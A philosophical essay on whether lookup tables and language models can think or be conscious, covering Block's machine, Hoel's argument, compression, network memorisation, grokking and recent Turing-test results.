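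A theorist could avoid the clash by tying the predictions to the reports. A behaviourist who defines seeing a cat as being able to report one will never find a mismatch. But then no experiment could count against the theory, so Kleiner and Hoel call it unfalsifiable. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (Ganesh, 2020) defends functionalist theories against their argument. Hoel later answered this sort of defence by arguing that a functionalist theory is trivial if its predictions always change in step with reports.

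Kleiner and Hoel explain why the problem doesn't arise for temperature. A physicist can calculate a gas's temperature from the motion of its molecules and then check the result with a thermometer, which responds to the temperature itself. Consciousness researchers usually assume that a system's physical state determines both the brain scan and the report, so they have no separate instrument for measuring the experience.

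One could try to avoid the problem by trusting reports only from humans. Kleiner and Hoel object that scientists would then have to ignore the behaviour of octopuses, whose nervous systems are very different from ours. They add that magnetic stimulation might change a person's brain activity without changing the person's report, so the problem could occur in humans too.

A less drastic option is to let the experimenter's inference depend on how a report was produced, whereas in their proof it depends only on the report itself. We normally take the source of evidence into account. Once we know that Jones is copying a grandmaster's moves, we can't judge his ability from his chess, though we can still judge other players from theirs. Similarly, an experimenter could trust an octopus's behaviour and discount a table's printouts, because somebody wrote "I see a cat" into the table before there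 was any cat to see. This requires only ordinary knowledge of how the words got there, not a theory of consciousness. The unfolded brain is a harder case, because its reports result from processing as intricate as our own.

### A table in place of a language model

In a 2026 paper, Hoel makes the lookup table central to the argument. He examines a basic language model of the kind companies deploy in chatbots, whose weights (its internal settings) were fixed by earlier training.

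Any fixed network that can receive only finitely many inputs has an equivalent table. A language model, for example, takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per input, it has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs. Its weights never change, so each input always produces the same probabilities, and a table could in principle list every input with its probabilities. The next token could then be chosen at random using the table's probabilities, just as it is with the network's. The same reasoning applies however the network is built, even if it contains loops, provided that it always starts from the same state and runs for a limited time.

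Hoel argues as follows:

1. A deployed language model computes a fixed input-output function.
2. A sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer between input and output can approximate that function as closely as one likes.
3. A lookup table can do whatever the one-layer network does.
4. The model, the one-layer network and the table all give the same replies, so the outward evidence about their experiences is the same.
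5. A theory on which the model is conscious must either count the table as conscious too, or give different verdicts where the evidence is the same.
6. If it counts the table as conscious, it is trivial. The table has no memory or internal activity, so the theory could be relying only on the replies, which are also the evidence for testing it.
7. If it gives different verdicts, the substitution has already falsified it.

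Hoel concludes that no falsifiable and non-trivial theory could count the model as conscious. He then assumes that some such theory is true, and infers that the model isn't conscious. The argument doesn't need the one-layer network to get from the model to the table, but Hoel uses it to show how few differences a defender of the model's consciousness can point to. Whatever makes the model conscious must disappear somewhere between the model and the table, and the one-layer network still has artificial neurons and connections.

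The sixth step leaves out a possibility. A supporter of IIT could call a particular table conscious because of the grid of logic gates inside it, regardless of its replies. Hoel would then have to reject IIT on the ground that it implies different conclusions about devices that give the same replies. The argument therefore depends mostly on the seventh step, which assumes that identical replies are equally good evidence whatever produced them.

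Bloggers soon published replies. *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?* objects that he assumes two major positions are false, illusionism and interactionist dualism. Illusionists hold that consciousness isn't what it seems to be, and interactionist dualists hold that a non-physical mind affects the body. If the dualists are right, a person's experience helps cause her report of it, much as temperature moves a thermometer. A follow-up, *Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails*, lists the belief that lookup tables aren't conscious among Hoel's starting points.

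*Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* objects instead that nobody could build a table of the required size, and that Hoel ignores computational complexity. The first objection is right, since a table for even the small model above would need far more rows than the universe could store. But in a plain-language account, *Proving (literally) that ChatGPT isn't conscious*, Hoel also names a substitute for the table, the shortest program that computes the same function. This program can't be longer than the original, so its size is no obstacle. However, it isn't obvious that such a program would feel nothing, and Hoel's argument is less intuitive without the table.

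### Systems that keep learning

If the argument worked against every system, it would show that no acceptable theory counts people as conscious. Hoel offers several reasons for treating people differently. One is that known methods could convert a small language model into a table step by step, whereas it isn't clear that anyone could define the input-output function of a human brain. His main reason is that people never stop learning. He calls a system static if its output for a given input never changes over time, except through randomness or changes that inputs didn't cause. He argues that a static table can't replace a system that keeps learning, so a theory that ties consciousness to continual learning escapes the dilemma. He treats continual learning as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, and he leaves open whether a model might be conscious during training.

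Block's machine is a difficult case for this exemption. Its rows cover the whole history of the conversation, so they can include what a learner would have learnt. The toy agent's six-row table does this on a small scale, because its answer to "What's my name?" depends on whether the judge has given her name. A larger table could do the same for a person who spends an hour learning a card game, with a row for every possible lesson and every mistake she would make after it. Such a table exists mathematically as long as the learner receives finitely many inputs in a limited time and responds to each history in a definite way or with definite probabilities.

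Hoel considers a table that takes the conversation's history as an input, and says it isn't a proper substitute for a person because it receives the whole conversation, while a person receives only the latest remark. He makes the same point about language models, which reread the whole conversation before each reply. But in the tree version of Block's machine, the judge types only the new remark, as she would to a person, and the machine keeps its place in the tree. Whether the history counts as an input or as a memory depends on where one draws the boundary of the machine.

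Hoel also says that a substitute for a learner must itself learn, for example by changing its internal memory. He could count each move to a new place in the tree version as learning, but a language model packaged with a stored record of the conversation would also learn in this minimal sense. If he requires something richer, such as lasting changes to the connections between neurons, the table lacks it but still gives all the learner's replies. A theory based on this richer kind of learning would then imply different conclusions about the learner and the table from the same evidence, which falsifies it by Hoel's standard.

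Hoel cites a proof by O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues that a fixed feedforward network can't reproduce a recurrent network whose connections change as it learns. He acknowledges that many of their results depend on limited resources and don't rule out an enormous system that contains every possible history, but he doubts that such a system could be finite. It couldn't be if it had to run forever, but every experiment ends, and a finite table could cover every possible history up to that point. He also can't rely on the table being physically impossible, because a table for a full-sized language model is physically impossible too.

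So Hoel's argument applies to people despite the learning exemption, at least over a limited time. Since people plainly are conscious, either no falsifiable and non-trivial theory of consciousness is true, or a true theory can classify two systems differently even when their replies are identical. Accepting the second possibility removes the main support for Hoel's conclusion about language models. It also allows a theorist to say that a person feels pain while a lookup table with the same replies does not.

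## What happens when the table is compressed

Nobody could build the full table, but much of it is repetition that a programmer could remove. In an example of McDermott's, the judge says his name is Pradeep and warns that he will ask about it later. Everything that could follow forms one branch of the tree. Judges called Michio and Fred each need another branch, though the replies may differ only where Aunt Bertha uses the name. The programmer can keep one branch, put a blank wherever the name occurs, and have the machine store the judge's name in a memory location called a register. When the judge asks for his name, the machine prints the contents of the register.

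Each additional register multiplies the reduction in the tree's size. Suppose the judge might give any of 10,000 names, and might also mention four other facts, such as his job and his home town, with 10,000 possibilities for each. The original tree needs a separate branch for every combination, which makes 10,000⁵, or 10²⁰, nearly identical branches, whereas a programmer using five registers needs only one branch.

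The branches are only nearly identical, however. The judge might ask how many letters his name has, or whether Aunt Bertha knows anyone else called Fred. A machine that can only copy the name can't answer either question. The programmer has to add new operations, such as a routine that counts letters, and new facts, such as a list of Aunt Bertha's acquaintances, which use up some of the space that compression saved.

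Registers also change how the machine works. In the original tree, the machine's place records everything the judge has said, but no part of that record stands for the name alone, whereas a register stores the name separately. An earlier remark puts the name in the register, and the machine then combines it with other stored material to produce later replies, which is a simple version of the causal role of a memory. The programmer can store Aunt Bertha's own past in the same way, so that every reply mentioning her husband takes his name from one place. Compression therefore restores the kind of stored fact that McDermott's unrolling discarded.

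McDermott points out that one can also merge branches by discarding the differences between them. If Aunt Bertha gets confused, or chatters without listening, two conversations that began differently can continue down the same branch. This saves storage without giving the machine anything like a memory.

### ELIZA and the hybrid machine

Block thought that programmers might find many such economies "without making the machine any smarter". His hybrid machine combines a fairly small number of trees with the tricks of ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, which takes about two hundred lines of BASIC. Besides ranking key words, ELIZA swaps pronouns, so it can answer "You don't agree with me" with "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?" It also saves sentences that contain "my". If a patient types "My boyfriend made me come here" and later makes a remark with no key word, ELIZA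 may ask whether the remark has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. If none of these tricks works, it prints a stock line such as "Who is the psychiatrist here, you or me?"

ELIZA's saved sentence is a register. It records something the patient said and affects a later reply, yet nobody supposes that ELIZA believes anything about a boyfriend. ELIZA can only print the sentence again with the pronouns changed. It can't infer that the patient came unwillingly, or use the sentence to interpret a later remark about a quarrel. A belief does more than a register because it combines with many other states, so adding a variable to a program isn't enough to give a machine beliefs.

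McDermott does not allow defenders of Block's argument to use such shortcuts. Even if five registers reduced the tree by a factor of 10²⁰, it would shrink only from 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes to 10¹⁷⁴⁸⁰. To save much more, he thinks, a programmer would have to do serious research on how to represent knowledge and how people change topics in conversation. He also warns that "one man's tricks are another man's trade". If "tricks" means programming techniques in general, any program that passes the Turing test could be described as Block's table plus some tricks.

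McDermott suspects that many people believe in the hybrid because they have seen chatbots. In the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the Turing test, interviews usually lasted five minutes and the organisers asked judges not to probe too sharply. Contestants recommended inventing zany characters and printing long prepared speeches to use up the time. Someone who knows how simple these programs are may wrongly imagine that a program ten times as long would survive an interview ten times as long. By McDermott's figures, each further remark multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 10³⁶⁷, so a script ten times as long covers hardly any more of them.

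### Which tables can be shortened

Mathematicians have a standard measure of how far a table can shrink, called Kolmogorov complexity. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, define it as the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols:

K(x) = the smallest l(p) such that U(p) = x

Here *x* is the string, *U* is the computer or programming language, and l(p) is the length of program *p* in bits. A program for 1010101010101010 can be "print 10 eight times", and the same instruction with a larger number would print a string a million digits long. The choice of language matters little for long strings, because any general-purpose language can run programs written in another by using a translator whose length doesn't depend on the string. No procedure can calculate K for every string, but simple arguments establish a good deal about it.

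Most strings can hardly be shortened at all. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1 programs that are more than *k* bits shorter, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can be shortened by more than *k* bits. For example, a table that gives an arbitrary yes or no to every possible 20-bit question has 2²⁰, or about a million, one-bit rows. Fewer than one such table in a thousand has a description at least eleven bits shorter than the table itself.

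Tables that a short program can generate are exceptions. The toy agent that remembers Ann's name follows two rules, and the judge has two possible remarks at each turn. For a fifty-turn conversation, the agent's table would have 2 + 4 + … + 2⁵⁰ rows, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. A program containing only the rules, a loop and the number 50 could print them all by applying the rules to every sequence of remarks. In general, if a program can produce the replies, the whole table has a description only slightly longer than that program. If a thousand bits for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses were enough to model Aunt Bertha for an hour, her table of 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes would have a description of about 10¹⁷ bits.

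A table can be full of sensible conversation and still have no short description. There is usually more than one sensible reply, so suppose Block's programmers found two good ones at every point in the tree and tossed a coin to choose between them. A description of the table would almost certainly need about one bit for every toss, or about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ bits. A short program that tossed its own coins might talk just as well, but it would give different replies, so nobody could recover the original table from it. A short description is therefore a sign that the replies have a common source, not just that they are good.

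The random numbers in McDermott's model of Aunt Bertha raise the same difficulty, because unrolling the model means drawing them in advance and fixing them in the table. If the model calculates them from a short seed number, as most computers do, a compressed description needs only the seed to reproduce them. If they come from a physical source, the description may have to list them all.

### Must the shortest program be a model of the speaker?

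It is tempting to think that the shortest program for Aunt Bertha's side of every conversation would have to be a model of Aunt Bertha. An argument for this might run as follows:

1. Her replies come from a brain that is far smaller than the table, so the table has a short description.
2. The shortest program uses every regularity in her replies that saves more space than it takes to state.
3. Those regularities result from what she believes, remembers and wants.
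4. So the shortest program contains states that correspond to her beliefs, memories and desires.

The first premise is plausible if a finite model of her brain is accurate enough and chance plays little part in her replies. The second is true by definition, because a program that missed such a saving wouldn't be the shortest. The third is roughly right, although some of the regularities come from English grammar or the world she talks about.

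The conclusion doesn't follow, because different methods can produce the same regularities. Suppose a boy adds the whole numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time and never makes a mistake. A program can get the same answers from the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The formula captures every regularity in his answers, but the program has no state that corresponds to his running total. His pauses would provide more evidence of his method, since he takes longer over larger numbers, and McDermott requires Block's machine to reproduce pauses. But a program could use the formula and calculate a suitable delay separately.

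The difficulty is worse when the replies come from an actress. Suppose she impersonates Aunt Bertha perfectly for an hour, whatever the judge types, and her own opinions never affect a reply. The shortest program for her replies would omit those opinions and her knowledge that she is acting, so it might well be a model of the absent Aunt Bertha rather than of the actress. Similarly, McDermott's sincere and lying programs share a table, and we couldn't tell which program it came from by compressing it.

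The shortest program might also be extremely slow. It might contain the laws of physics and an early state of the world, then calculate everything up to Aunt Bertha's conversation. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an alternative measure, from the computer scientist Leonid Levin, that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. Even on this measure, a program that takes a million times as many steps counts as only about twenty bits longer, so the best program might still not resemble any psychologist's account of Aunt Bertha.

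A program of 10¹⁷ bits can't contain a separate answer for more than a tiny fraction of 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, so it has to work out nearly every reply from material that it also uses for others. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson objected to the uncompressed table because it doesn't do this.

### The inheritance argument

Someone who accepts Block's verdict on the table might try to extend it to any compressed version:

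1. The table has no mind.
2. The compressed program gives the same replies as the table.
3. So the compressed program has no mind.

The argument needs the further premise that two systems which give the same replies either both have minds or both lack them. Block's machine was meant to refute that premise. With it, the argument would also prove too much, because it would show that the real Aunt Bertha has no mind if the programmers matched the table to her, as Block supposed they could.

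On Block's view, whether a system thinks depends on how it processes information, and compression changes the processing. Registers, rules and intermediate results replace the search through stored conversations. The compressed program may still have no mind, but showing this would require examining the compressed program's own processing.

McDermott's inference in the other direction, from a thinking program to its unrolled table, needs the same missing premise. But anyone who accepts that premise can't consistently call the table mindless, because Aunt Bertha has a mind and the premise implies that anything matching her replies has one too.

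Small changes can add up to a large one when the table is compressed, just as they can when a programmer unrolls a thinking program into a table. So even if no single compression step makes the machine any smarter, a series of them could, and compressing in small steps doesn't rescue the inheritance argument.

Another attempt appeals to Block's point that the programmers had thought of every reply individually. Registers weaken this reason, because a programmer can write a reply with a blank for the judge's name, and the machine can then greet a judge called Michio in a sentence nobody had thought of. Filling in a blank takes little if any intelligence. But as the table is compressed further, the machine has to work out more and more of the replies itself, and Block's point doesn't apply to those.

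One kind of compression leaves Block's objection intact. A short program might write out the entire table before the conversation starts, and a simple routine would then look up each reply. The stored program would be compact, but during the conversation the judge would be dealing with Block's machine. Whether the objection applies therefore depends on how the machine produces its replies, and the length of its description is at best a clue to that.

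### Compactness as a test

Dennett's amendment ruled out methods whose demands grow exponentially. Dowe and Hajek (1997), in *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, proposed a different addition to the test. McDermott describes it as requiring a program of reasonable size, which has therefore compressed its information about the world, while Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe it as a Turing test with added problems of inductive inference, in which the subject must find a general rule from examples. The proposal was partly a reply to Searle's Chinese room, and Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues explain in *Turing Machines and Recursive Turing Tests* that it forced the subject to learn.

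The difference between the descriptions is crucial for Block's machine. Finding a rule is a form of compression, because the rule is shorter than the examples it generates. The C-test, which Hernández-Orallo developed independently at about the same time, consists of problems like these:

| Series | Next letter | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| a, d, g, j | m | Move forward three letters each time. |
| a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g | Alternate two series, one going backwards by one letter and the other forwards by two. |

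A person who continues a new series correctly has probably found the rule. But Block's table already contains "m" and "g", along with the answer to every other problem a judge could type in the hour, so adding induction problems would not exclude it. A limit on size would, but adopting one, like adopting Dennett's amendment, means conceding psychologism. Dowe and Hájek seem to have recognised this, since they called the 1998 version of their proposal "non-behavioural".

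In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahoney (1999) suggested replacing the Turing test with a measure of how well a machine compresses a standard collection of texts. He observed that a machine can win the imitation game if the judge finds its replies less surprising, on average, than a person's. The best possible compression requires more, because the machine must assign the correct probability to everything a person might write next. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues have since proposed a test of current AI models based on compression and prediction rather than on questions designed for people.

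Compactness is good evidence that a machine isn't looking up its replies, but it isn't enough to define intelligence. These tests don't show that intelligence *is* compression, and Dowe, Hernández Orallo and Das warn against a "naive" version of that view in *Compression and intelligence* (2011). An ordinary file compressor can shorten a novel by finding repeated sequences of letters, without understanding the plot. Intelligence doesn't strictly require a small program either. If a thinking program had an enormous table attached that it never consulted, it would exceed a size limit but would presumably still think.

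In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, relative to its built-in knowledge and experience. He argues that skill alone is a poor sign of intelligence, because a developer can produce any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Block's table is the extreme case, since its programmers supplied every skill in advance. A limit on size would not exclude a pocket calculator, but Chollet's definition does, because a calculator never learns.

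However, a judge who saw only the replies could not apply Chollet's definition to the table, because a table can imitate someone learning a card game. The judge can tell that the table has acquired no skill only by finding out where its abilities came from, since its programmers wrote both the mistakes and the improvements in advance.

### Simulating a person

The three simulators that Block called arguably unintelligent, which work from your particles, your neurons or your psychology, are all far more compact than the table. Even the particle simulator, at a thousand bits for each of the roughly 10²⁹ particles in a human body, needs only 10³² bits, while the table has 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes. A size limit that excludes every table of this kind could therefore admit all three simulators. They challenge the view that compactness and sensible talk are together sufficient for intelligence, but not the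 view that compactness is merely necessary.

In part of an argument about the psychological simulator, Block imagined a robot that looks and acts like you but has a computer in place of a brain. The computer converts each question into a description, deduces from a theory of your psychology what you would answer, and makes the robot say it. Block then replaced the computer with a very small man who speaks only Chinese and has a manual of your psychology in Chinese. If someone asked you "Who is your favourite philosopher?", you would think for a moment and say "Heraclitus". When the robot is asked the same question, the man works out that you would make the noise "Heraclitus" and has the robot's voice box produce it, although he understands neither the question nor the answer. Block found it far from obvious that working out someone's thoughts in this way amounts to having them, and even less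 obvious that working out their feelings amounts to having those.

McDermott's complaint about misplaced anthropomorphism applies here because the little man is only one part of the robot. Block also distrusted such intuitions. His final reason for denying that the robot thinks was that the causal relations among its states do not match those among yours.

A defender of simulated minds can use this reason to argue against Block. Suppose the neural simulator stores a number for each neuron's activity. Where one of your neurons would excite another, the first number raises the second, and if the first had been lower, the second would have been lower too. Similarly, a psychological simulator might have one state for the belief that it is raining and another for the wish to stay dry, which together produce a third for the intention to take an umbrella. A sufficiently detailed simulation of either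 kind has causal relations that do seem to mirror yours, so by his standard it should count as intelligent.

Block's reason better fits a different sort of device, one that deduces what you will say from a general theory, through steps that correspond to nothing in your head. His discussion covers both sorts. He writes that the psychological simulator computes "the changes of state" of your mechanisms, which suggests that it goes through your states in order. But he also writes that the robot's computer deduces "the product of your cogitations", which it could do by a quite different route. The two sorts of device might be equally compact and give identical answers, but Block's reason for denying intelligence applies only to the sort that doesn't go through your states.

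Block could object that the first device also contains only descriptions of mental states, and that descriptions of thoughts needn't be thoughts. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, but a simulated calculator gives real sums, because adding is getting from numbers to their total by a suitable method. Block accepts that some systems think by manipulating symbols, so he has reason to treat thought more like addition than like a storm. Experience may be different, because if the biological theorists are right, a simulation could reproduce every causal relation among your mental states and still feel nothing.

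## Are trained neural networks lookup tables?

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible inputs of a thousand tokens, and a lookup table would need a row for each. Whatever the model learns in training has to fit into its parameters, or weights. Developers seldom publish the size of their largest models, but 10¹² parameters is a reasonable round figure. The table would then have 10⁴⁹⁸⁸ rows for every parameter in the model.

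So no language model stores the full table. A model might still store a great deal, and it is still unclear how much of its output it retrieves and how much it works out.

### The charge

Millière and Buckner (2024) wrote in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that GPT-4, then the leading model, could strike philosophers as a thought experiment come to life, and gave several reasons to suspect that it was a Blockhead. Its training text probably ran to trillions of tokens, including conversations by hundreds of millions of people, and so may have contained answers to many of the questions people later asked it. Neural networks are also very good at memorising. Researchers have trained them on millions of examples with randomly assigned labels, and the networks learnt every label even though there was no principle to discover. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI, which makes GPT-4,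 citing long passages from the newspaper's articles that the model had reproduced. Millière and Buckner compare a model that only reproduced memorised text to a student who finds an exam's answer key online and copies it out.

Millière and Buckner propose to treat the charge that language models are lookup tables as a null hypothesis, an assumption that stands until evidence refutes it. Psychologists who study animals have a similar rule, Morgan's Canon, under which they don't credit an animal with reasoning if a reflex would explain what it did. Millière and Buckner conclude that the hypothesis is false, because language models can blend patterns from their training text into new sentences as well as recite it.

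The count above is enough to refute the literal claim that a trained network is a lookup table. It doesn't rule out a weaker version, in which a model might store a very large number of passages and answers, find the one closest to the question, and change a few words. This would be a partial table, like the student's answer key, and could describe some of a model's replies accurately and others poorly.

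### How much a network can store

Measuring how much a model has stored requires separating what it has memorised from what it can work out. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that has seen the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" with its 31-digit answer. If the model can do the multiplication, a correct answer doesn't show that it stored those digits. They therefore define memorisation by compression, using the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity. A model has memorised a text to the extent that someone can encode the text in fewer bits using the model than using only a good general knowledge of similar texts.

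In their main experiment, Morris and colleagues trained small models on strings of 64 tokens, each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so that there was no general knowledge to learn. Each string takes 704 bits to write down, and knowing the other strings doesn't shorten it, so any saving that the trained model makes possible must come from memory. As they added more strings, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at a limit that depended on the model's size. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 strings. Across models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of every parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

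Other measurements are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the figure with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, which came from models trained on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits in an experiment with random labels. The amount seems to depend on the network and on what it has to store. Nobody has measured it this way in a model with a trillion parameters, which would be fifty thousand times larger than the largest model in the random-string experiment.

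The differences hardly affect the comparison with a table. At 3.6 bits each, 10¹² parameters hold 3.6 × 10¹² bits. A table that recorded only the likeliest next token for each input would need about 17 bits per row. It would fit easily for two-token inputs, which require 10¹⁰ rows, but three-token inputs require 10¹⁵ rows, several thousand times too many. A model that stored only a complete table could therefore respond to at most two tokens at a time, which is often less than two words.

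A model also could not hold its whole training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. By their estimate, it can memorise about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 500 tokens of training text. An ordinary English token conveys several bits, by Shannon's estimate of one bit per character.

When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with real text, the models memorised individual passages until they were full. With more training text than the models could hold, memorisation fell and the models began to predict unfamiliar text better. The researchers suggest this may be because a model without room for each passage has to store what many passages have in common. They also tested whether the models could continue a passage word for word from its first 32 tokens. Models with very small training sets could complete every passage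 they had seen. Models with large training sets completed passages they had seen about as often as passages they hadn't. Evidently, a model can reproduce a passage without having stored it, because some passages are easy to predict.

That result applies to training text from which the researchers had carefully removed duplicates. A famous speech or a much-copied news article may occur thousands of times on the internet, so memorising it improves a model's predictions more. The newspaper's complaint can therefore be right about particular articles, even though most of the training text left almost no separate trace in the model.

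### From stored sums to a method

These measurements show that a network has limited room to memorise, but not what it does when that room runs out. Researchers have worked this out almost completely in one small case. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small networks to add modulo 113, which is addition on a clock face with 113 hours. On this clock 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than a full turn.

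There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, possible sums. The researchers used 30 per cent of them, about 3,830, for training and kept the rest for testing. The network soon answered all the training sums correctly and nearly all the test sums wrongly, just as a table with 3,830 rows would. The researchers kept training it on the same sums, and after about 10,000 passes its accuracy on the test sums rose to almost 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

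Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network added. It treats each number as a rotation around a circle and combines two rotations with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* · cos *wb* − sin *wa* · sin *wb*

Here *w* sets how far each step moves around the circle. To score a possible answer *c*, the network in effect rotates back by *c* steps and computes cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*). If *c* is correct, the rotation ends at the starting point and the cosine reaches its maximum, 1.

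One circle isn't enough to separate the correct answer clearly from the wrong ones. If each step is 14/113 of a turn, an answer that is wrong by 8 lands only 1/113 of a turn from the starting point, because 8 × 14 is 112, and it scores 0.998, the cosine of that angle. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles with different step sizes, and only the correct answer scores 1 on all five. On the circle where each step is 35/113 of a turn, the same wrong answer is almost opposite the starting point and scores −0.99.

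The researchers confirmed this account by removing step sizes from the network's calculation. Its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when they removed the five it relied on, but rose slightly when they removed all the others. They also tracked the method during training and found that it developed gradually while the test results were still poor. The results improved suddenly later, when training had removed the leftover memorised answers. The networks they tested didn't show this improvement without a training rule that penalises large parameters.

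This network had enough room to memorise the complete addition table, so lack of room can't explain why it stopped memorising. Its published dimensions give it more than 200,000 parameters, and the table takes about 87,000 bits, which would fit even at 0.78 bits per parameter. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a better explanation, from Varma and colleagues. Memorised answers and a general method compete inside the network, and the penalty on large parameters favours whichever produces the right answers with smaller parameters. Memorising another sum requires larger parameters, while a general method that already works can handle it without any increase. Varma and colleagues used this account to predict that a network could also lose its general method under some conditions, and then confirmed it.

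*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reproduces the result for 113 and finds related methods in networks trained on other operations of the same general type. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), networks learn modular addition by one of two methods, called "Clock" and "Pizza", so one can't tell from the answers alone which method a network has learnt. The same paper mentions work on ordinary addition of long numbers, in which networks split the problem into a separate stream for each digit and used different procedures for different positions.

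Nanda and colleagues' network gave about 8,900 correct answers that were not in its training data. This refutes the claim people sometimes make that a network trained only to match examples can do no more than store them. But the network is tiny, and its task has a neat mathematical solution that conversation lacks, so it doesn't show that a language model uses a comparable method to answer a question about divorce law or a friend's bad mood.

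### A language model with a lookup table added

Engineers have also begun to build models that deliberately combine storage and computation. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), Cheng, Tian and colleagues at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek observe that much of any text consists of names and stock phrases. A standard language model has nowhere to look these up, so it has to use several of its early layers to recognise, for example, that a run of tokens is the name of one person. They describe this as using a lot of computation to rebuild a static lookup table every time.

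The Engram module contains a large lookup table. It uses a fixed formula to convert the last few tokens into addresses in the table, and retrieves a list of numbers from each address. Different phrases sometimes share an address, and a phrase may mean different things in different places, so the model compares the retrieved numbers with its own processing of the wider context. If the two don't fit, a gate reduces the retrieved numbers towards zero.

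Cheng and colleagues also measured how much lookup is useful. They used networks made up of many "experts", only a few of which run for each token, so most of the parameters are idle at any moment. They kept the total size and the amount of computation fixed, and varied the share of idle parameters given to Engram. A share of 20 to 25 per cent worked best. In the larger of two sets of experiments, with networks of about 10 billion parameters, this lowered the error in predicting the next token from 1.7248 to 1.7109. Giving Engram about 60 per cent worked roughly as well as giving it nothing, and larger shares made the models worse. Cheng and colleagues concluded that "memory cannot replace computation" in these conditions.

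They then built a model of 27 billion parameters and compared it with one of the same size that had no Engram. The model with Engram scored 3.4 points higher on a test of general knowledge, where one might expect a lookup table to help, but 5 points higher on a set of difficult reasoning problems. Their explanation is that the early layers no longer had to reconstruct familiar phrases and could contribute to harder work. These are the developers' own results, and the improvement in prediction is small. Still, the results count against the idea that a model that looks up more must reason less well.

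Engram is a lookup table in the ordinary sense, but it differs from Block's machine in two relevant ways. It looks up only the last few tokens instead of the whole conversation, so it avoids the exponential growth that makes Block's table impossible. It also retrieves numbers that later layers may use or suppress, rather than a finished reply. People do something similar when they recall that seven times eight is fifty-six during a long multiplication, and we don't conclude that they are lookup tables.

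### Altered questions

If a student has memorised the answers to last year's exam, a teacher can find out by changing the questions. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call the corresponding argument about language models the "robustness strategy". A system that has an ability should succeed at every task for which that ability is enough. If a model solves a standard problem but fails when someone makes a trivial change to it, the ability is no longer the best explanation of its success on the original. Critics have used this strategy to argue that language models don't understand other people's beliefs, because small changes to well-known psychological tests made the models fail.

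When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, early or small language models often answered "Two" without pointing out that the ark was Noah's. They seem to have matched a pattern (a biblical figure, animals, an ark) to the usual answer without checking the name. This pattern is more like one of ELIZA's tricks than a row in a table, since it also covers wordings that nobody has used before. A model might contain a huge number of equally narrow rules. So there are many possibilities between a partial table and a general method, and a model may use different ones for different questions.

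However, people also answer "Two". Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and they don't infer from it that people can't tell Moses from Noah. Grzankowski and colleagues use the example to argue that a system may make a predictable mistake because it takes a shortcut, even though it has the ability in question. Other failures have even less to do with thinking. Language models have had trouble counting the letter *r* in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limitation of perception. They accept that failures can be informative once one has considered explanations like these.

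Block's machine would pass every such robustness test, because it has a row for the question about Noah, another for the question about Moses, and others for every misspelling of both. Language models that fail on altered questions therefore differ from Block's machine, and their failures are evidence of a *partial* table or a collection of narrow rules. Success on altered questions cannot by itself distinguish a general method from a complete table. But a complete table is physically impossible, so a real model's success counts in favour of computation, provided the training text didn't already cover the changes.

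### The machines that passed

Block had to imagine a machine that could pass the Turing test. In March 2025, Jones and Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that two language models had passed it. A journal published a longer version a year later as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Each judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen. The judges were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online, and the first two experiments produced 1,023 games of up to five minutes.

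Some of the models received only a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, along with background information such as recent news. Others also received a character to play, a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In a third experiment, 205 people recruited online played 396 games that lasted fifteen minutes each. The table shows how often the judges took the machine for the person:

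| Machine | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a character | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with a character | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a character | 56% | 56% |
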